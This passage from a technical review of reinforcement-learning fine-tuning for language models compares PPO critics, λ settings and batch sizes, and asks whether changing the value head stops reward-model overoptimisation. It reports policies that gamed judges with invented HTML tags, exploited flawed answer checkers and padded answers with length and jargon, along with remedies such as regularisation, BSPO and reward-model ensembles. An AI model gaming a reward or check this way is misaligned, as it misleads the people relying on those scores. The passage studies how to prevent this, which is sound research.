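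*TPPO* reports the opposite pattern, with a small measured gain in the critic's accuracy but a large gain in benchmark scores. Its critic predicts value by adding up a contribution from every token so far, so each change in value corresponds to a particular token. When critics learned from the same fixed policy, this design predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, up from 50.7%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. But in full training, the average score across ten benchmarks rose by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Small improvements may add up over thousands of tokens. The new critic also keeps its predictions between 0 and 1, which Qi and colleagues found helpful in itself, so better tracking of each step may not fully explain the higher scores.

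### Larger batches remove noise but not bias

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They varied the batch size and the amount of bootstrapping in the policy's advantages, but always trained the critic on Monte Carlo targets.

They describe each method with two numbers. Its alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, so c = 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. Its noise scale, ν, is the batch size at which the variance from sampling equals the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is then approximately

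c/√(1 + ν/B)

The numerator comes from the average gradient, and the denominator comes from noise, which makes the estimated gradient longer by a factor of about √(1 + ν/B) without moving it any further in the right direction. A larger batch shrinks ν/B towards zero, but the cosine can never rise above c.

For example, suppose heavily bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 100 responses per batch, PPO's expected cosine is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.22. With 10,000 responses, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.91. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,200 responses.

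Wei and colleagues tested this account on two simulated control tasks, where they could calculate a nearly exact gradient from about two million trials. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the formula's median error was 0.003. PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint after the start of training, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, PPO's alignment fell further as training went on.

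GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah also rose from 144 for five-action tasks to 4,032 for 200-action tasks. When one final score covers more actions, each action's effect is harder to detect, so a method without a critic needs larger batches.

The results for language models were similar. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model, with three training runs per entry. A smaller α means more bootstrapping. For a long response, the final score's weight in the first token's advantage is about 0.005% at α = 0.1, 14% at α = 0.5 and 51% at α = 1.5.

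| Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

In small batches, every version of PPO beat GRPO. As batches grew, the most heavily bootstrapped version fell behind, and the others ended up matching GRPO. The formula predicts this pattern, although Wei and colleagues compared alignment and noise with training results only in the control tasks.

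Heavy bootstrapping lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points in the two largest batches, far less than in the failures that Yuan and Qi and their colleagues saw. Wei and colleagues had pretrained the critic and given it Monte Carlo targets, which probably kept its errors small. Bootstrapping in the policy's advantages seems to do moderate harm when the critic is sound, and serious harm when the critic is poorly initialized or trained on targets that contain its own errors.

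They also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to carry out tasks in a computer terminal over as many as 64 turns. With 128 attempts per batch, PPO at α = 0.5 scored 33.8% and GRPO scored 29.1%. With 2,048 attempts, all the methods scored within 0.6 points of one another. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

Whether the critic saved computation depended on the number of attempts. PPO with 128 attempts per batch roughly matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

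### Why studies disagree about λ

Some studies get their best results at λ = 1 and others slightly below it:

| Study | Task | Policy's λ | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Chat replies averaging up to about 60 tokens | 0, 0.5, 0.95, 1 | 1 |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Mathematics, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.95 to 1 | 1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Competition mathematics, about 8,000 tokens | 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 1 | 0.99 |
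| Qi and colleagues | 1,460 solvable mathematics problems | 0.99, 1, length-adaptive | Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 |
| *Le Critique* | Reasoning puzzles, up to 8,192 tokens | 0.999888, 1 | 0.999888 |

Batch size explains some of this, since bootstrapping helps most in small batches. *Le Critique* used 128 responses per batch, a size at which Wei and colleagues also found a critic useful. But bootstrapping isn't always necessary for that benefit. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of the version with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1, so nearly all the benefit in those tasks came from using the critic as a baseline.

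Response length also matters, because at λ = 0.99 an advantage draws mainly on the next 100 tokens or so. That might be an entire chat reply, but it is about 1% of an 8,192-token solution. *Le Critique* argues that several earlier studies compared λ = 1 only with values so low that the final reward had almost no weight at the start of a response. It chose λ = 0.999888 so that the final reward would keep about 40% of its weight across 8,192 tokens. Lowering λ from 1 to this value clearly improved the reward, both for an ordinary critic and for one that could see the answer, though with only two training runs each. A search that goes straight from 0.99 to 1 would miss this range.

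But a low weight on the final reward isn't always harmful. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, λ = 0.99 beat λ = 1 by 12.5 points, even though it gave the final reward almost no direct weight in the early tokens' advantages. Those advantages depended on the critic, which had learned from final rewards, so its predictions could carry information about them.

The best λ therefore also depends on how good the critic is. Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose critic could barely rank the next steps, got their best results at λ = 1. Yuan and colleagues preferred a lower λ for the policy after pretraining the critic and giving it Monte Carlo targets. Someone who uses the same λ for the critic and the policy may blame the policy's bootstrapping for damage that the critic's targets caused.

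The setting that learns fastest can also differ from the one that produces the best final model. In Qi and colleagues' small test, λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME soon began to fall. Training was slower at λ = 1, but accuracy did not decline in this way. The length-adaptive setting trained faster than λ = 1 and overfitted less than λ = 0.99.

There is much less evidence about the best λ for a learned reward. In Ahmadian and colleagues' chat experiment, λ = 1 worked best, but the next highest value they tried was 0.95, which gives the final score only about 5% of the weight at the start of a 60-token reply. Values such as 0.99 or 0.995 might have done better.

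Qi and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a modern test, in which a language model scored open-ended responses against written criteria. With their changes to the critic, the policy learned faster than with GRPO-style training, though the latter eventually caught up. But they measured success with the same judge that supplied the reward, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored higher.

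## Does removing or changing the value head stop exploitation of the reward model?

Removing the value head does not stop a policy from exploiting a wrong reward. Changing it can help, but only if the change gives the critic information about where the reward model is unreliable. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, which has no critic. But best-of-n does not train a policy, so training methods without a critic are a closer test.

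### Training without a critic

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to solve school mathematics problems. They used the same version of GRPO throughout and changed the reward. In some runs, a program checked the final answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems, in per cent.

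| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the larger model reached 72.9% with the program and 1.9% with the judge. The models had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Neither set of runs had a critic, so value errors cannot explain the difference. The larger model's results appear to come from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a 71-point gap.

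Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation as a remedy, which penalises the squared length of the policy gradient. This steers training towards policies whose proxy reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. They reason that similar responses should have similar gold rewards, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error. Their proof covers continuous actions rather than tokens, and they warn that the method could also favour a broad region where the proxy is wrong.

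A milder version of the problem appeared with reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4.1-Nano, which also judged the results. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy beat the reference responses 12.8% of the time before and after unregularised training. It reached 16.9% with a KL penalty and 18.5% with gradient regularisation.

Other critic-free experiments also show exploitation of the reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal questions in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 points, and the answers had become longer and contained more legal jargon.

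In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), policies learned to exploit a flawed answer checker even when trained with exact expected gradients, which require no critic and avoid sampling noise because they don't use sampled responses. Policies trained using GRPO with eight responses per prompt also learned to exploit the checker.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods remove more of the machinery. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength β:

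π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Solving for the reward gives β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where that term cancels, and trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. DPO has no critic and no separate reward model, and the policy generates no new responses during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven KL penalty strengths each, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL budget grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With large budgets, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while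 the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' law for PPO, d(α − β ln d), fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The fit therefore does not show that the two methods fail for the same reason. *RePO* (2025) found the same rise and fall with a method that does not use the initial policy as a reference.

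Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall with an example that has three possible responses. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. If the initial policy gives A and B equal probability, any new policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. That includes a policy that produces A and B 50% of the time each, and one that produces C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. The comparisons provide no basis for choosing between these policies, so training can drift towards C.

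A reward model has the same gap in its data, but the gap causes failure in a different way. PPO searches for responses that the reward model overrates, whereas DPO never scores new responses. DPO therefore shows that preference learning can go wrong without a critic, and GRPO is the better comparison with PPO.

### Why a more accurate critic is not enough

As in the earlier example of the half-written summary, even a perfect critic leaves the policy moving towards overrated responses. Write p for the proxy reward, g for the gold reward and e for the reward error. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy on average follows

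∇E_π[p] = ∇E_π[g] + ∇E_π[e]

when the critic is only a baseline. A better critic makes the update less noisy, which helps the policy climb both terms.

Changing or removing the value head could still help indirectly if it reduces noise. Some of PPO's movement away from the initial policy is random drift, so with less noise the policy might reach the same proxy reward while staying closer to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. But the policy could also find an exploit sooner.

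*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) analyses training with exact gradients, where a baseline would make no difference. It proves that the time needed to raise any reward, including the gold reward, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the proxy reward among the initial policy's responses to a prompt. If v is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Training can therefore be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one if the accurate model gives likely responses nearly equal scores. The critic changes neither this variance nor how the reward model ranks responses.

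With λ below 1, the critic's errors affect the average update and could slow exploitation or speed it up. A critic whose value estimates don't yet reflect a newly overrated phrase would slow the policy's shift toward that phrase for a while. A critic that overrates the phrase even more than the reward model does would speed up that shift.

The direct test would be to train PPO several times against the same reward model, changing only λ or the critic, and compare gold reward at equal proxy reward. A brief search found no such experiment. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), for instance, implements both PPO and GRPO, but comparing the two would not isolate the critic's effect, because GRPO removes the critic and also gives every token in a response the same credit.

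### A critic that marks down unfamiliar text

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai et al.) comes closest to that test. It presents behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), a version of PPO whose critic is changed to predict a very low value after any token that would be unusual in the reward model's training data.

BSPO first finds those tokens. A reward model normally replaces a language model's next-token output with a single score. BSPO keeps both outputs and trains them together, so the same network scores responses and estimates each next token's probability in the preference data. BSPO treats a token as supported if that probability is above 0.0001.

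To check whether support matters, the researchers collected responses from an ordinary PPO run and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the PPO response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when it contained at least one unsupported token. Random guessing would give 50%. In two more runs, agreement was 71.56% versus 62.25% and 74.81% versus 59.01%. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common as training went on.

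BSPO then changes the Bellman operator, the rule that computes a new value estimate from a reward and the next estimates. For a token y after text s, the new rule is

Q(s,y) = r + γ × (average of Q(s′,y′) over the policy's next tokens y′), if y is supported

Q(s,y) = Q_min, if y is not supported

where Q_min is the lowest return possible. The rule takes an average rather than a maximum, so it adds no maximisation bias. Bootstrapping passes the low value back to earlier text, in proportion to how often the policy goes on to write the unsupported token. Once the policy writes only supported tokens, the values of supported tokens are the same as an ordinary critic's.

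In practice, BSPO's critic predicts V rather than Q. Its target is −15 just after an unsupported token, and otherwise the next reward plus its own prediction for the next state. The rest is ordinary PPO with GAE, so the −15 penalty can affect the policy only through bootstrapping.

In a small example, the policy writes a supported token 90% of the time, leading to a proxy reward of 1, and an unsupported token 10% of the time, leading to an inflated proxy reward of 3. One more supported token follows in each case, with γ = 1 and no KL penalty. Before the policy chooses between them, the ordinary critic predicts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, while BSPO's critic predicts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−15) = −0.6.

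| Advantage | Ordinary critic, any λ | BSPO, λ = 0 | BSPO, λ = 0.95 | BSPO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported token | −0.2 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Unsupported token | +1.8 | −14.4 | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| Unsupported minus supported | +2.0 | −16.0 | +1.1 | +2.0 |

At λ = 1, the difference between the two tokens is the same as with an ordinary critic, because the predictions act only as a baseline. At λ = 0.95, a single unsupported token keeps a smaller lead, but ten consecutive unsupported tokens would turn the lead of 2.0 into a deficit of about 5.2. A neural critic may also assign lower values to the text after an unsupported token, which would strengthen the penalty. BSPO therefore depends heavily on λ, but the paper's list of settings does not include it.

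In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons, which were used to train proxy models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and every method used the same proxy design. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising alongside the proxy reward at all three proxy sizes, while most of the other methods overoptimised.

Dai and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won against the initial model.

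| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

In a separate comparison, DPO won 62% of the time against PPO but only 26% against BSPO.

These results do not show that ordinary value errors caused the overoptimisation. BSPO's critic is designed to be wrong about the proxy reward, and it contains information that an ordinary critic lacks. A critic-free method could use the same information if it were put into the reward instead, as a penalty on each unsupported token. The paper does not test this, so whether the critic is the best place for the penalty remains open.

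BSPO also does not correct the proxy's errors on familiar text. Even on supported pairs, the proxy disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. A response can also be unusual as a whole even if every token in it is ordinary, for example when an answer is far too long. In these experiments, BSPO's responses stayed moderate in length while PPO's approached the limit, so the penalty prevented at least some of this problem.

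### Two critics in Q-learning

The classic remedies for overestimation use a second value estimate. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two value functions, A and B. To update A, it lets A choose the next action and B supply that action's value:

r + γ Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′,a)

Van Hasselt and colleagues used a version of this when they tested a changed target on Atari games, with an older copy of the network as B. If B's errors are independent of A's, choosing the action with A adds no upward bias.

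TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proposed for simulated robots, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. This usually makes the target too low. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because the policy avoids underrated actions, so it does not spread underestimates the way it spreads overestimates.

The earlier example with two worthless actions shows the difference. Each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1, and TD3's policy picks the action that the first critic rates higher.

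| Value used in the target | Average error per step | Total over ten undiscounted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | +0.5 | +5 |
| Double Q-learning | 0 | 0 |
| Lower of two critics | −0.25 | −2.5 |

Both remedies correct the number that goes into the next target, and this is enough to stop the excess from growing.

A fixed reward model isn't trained on targets built from its own scores, so correcting an overestimated score achieves much less than correcting a bootstrapped value. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the winner's proxy reward averaged 2.50 and its gold reward 1.25. If a second reward model with independent errors of the same size scored the winner, its score would average 1.25, the same as the gold reward. This would reveal the overestimate, but best-of-16 would still return the same response.

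In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. One model then picked the best of n responses, and the others scored its pick. Models from a different pretraining run scored it much lower than models from the same run did, and this gap remained in larger models. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore share many of their errors.

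### Several reward models

To change which response wins, the scores have to go into the choice itself. The simplest way is to average several reward models, which cancels the errors they do not share. If a model's error has a shared part with variance s² and a private part with variance q², the average of k models has an error variance of

s² + q²/k

Applied to best-of-16, with gold rewards and errors both of variance 1, this gives the following average gold rewards:

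| Share of error variance common to all models | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Taking the lowest score from several reward models has a different effect from taking the lower of two value estimates, as TD3 does. For five reward models with independent standard normal errors, the lowest error averages −1.16. In Q-learning, a downward shift like this offsets the upward bias from taking the maximum, but subtracting 1.16 from every response's score does not change which response wins. The lowest of the five errors also has a variance of about 0.45, against 0.2 for their average, so the average ranks responses more accurately when the errors are ordinary noise. The minimum helps with rare, large errors. If a trick earns 20 extra points from one model in five, the average still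 gives it 4 extra points, while the minimum gives it none as long as another model scores it correctly. If all five models give it 20 extra points, it keeps all 20 under either method.

Taking the minimum over several reward models also requires their scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so one model might score every response to a prompt five points lower than the other models do and always have the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty that keeps the sum of the scores in each pair of responses close to zero. The two critics in TD3 do not have this problem because both learn to predict the same returns.

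In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. The five models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided the preference labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement.

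With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising disagreement between its members showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, but using the average reward led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, removed the rest without visibly lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. PPO's critic could have contributed to the difference from best-of-n, since λ was 0.95. However, PPO also moved much further from the initial policy, up to a KL divergence of around 150 against 8.4 nats for best-of-n,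 so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used human preferences and tested two kinds of ensemble, one whose members came from different pretraining runs and one whose members differed only in fine-tuning, which take less compute to train. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single model beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Averaging rewards across a fine-tuning ensemble raised this to 87.3%, and averaging across a pretraining ensemble raised it to 90%. PPO still overoptimised against many of the ensembles, though least often against those from different pretraining runs.

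Some exploits survived because every reward model in the ensemble extrapolated in the same direction and rewarded them, so the models' agreement was not evidence that they were right. In chat, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, but roughly half of the policy's responses did after PPO training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

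The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty to stop PPO from overoptimising. A gold model's labels may also be easier for reward models to learn than human labels. In BSPO's main experiments, ensembles of four reward models overoptimised too.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation, including several scoring heads on one shared network and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. Sharing more of the network saves computation, but the ensemble members probably also share more errors. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to give cautious scores. Before this fine-tuning, the policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When trained with the cautious model, it did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from the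 initial policy.

In Q-learning, taking the lower of two critics' estimates can also fail when the critics share errors, but new experience can still correct both. In RLHF, trying an overrated response produces the same inflated score, so the correction has to come from new human judgements or another source outside the reward models.
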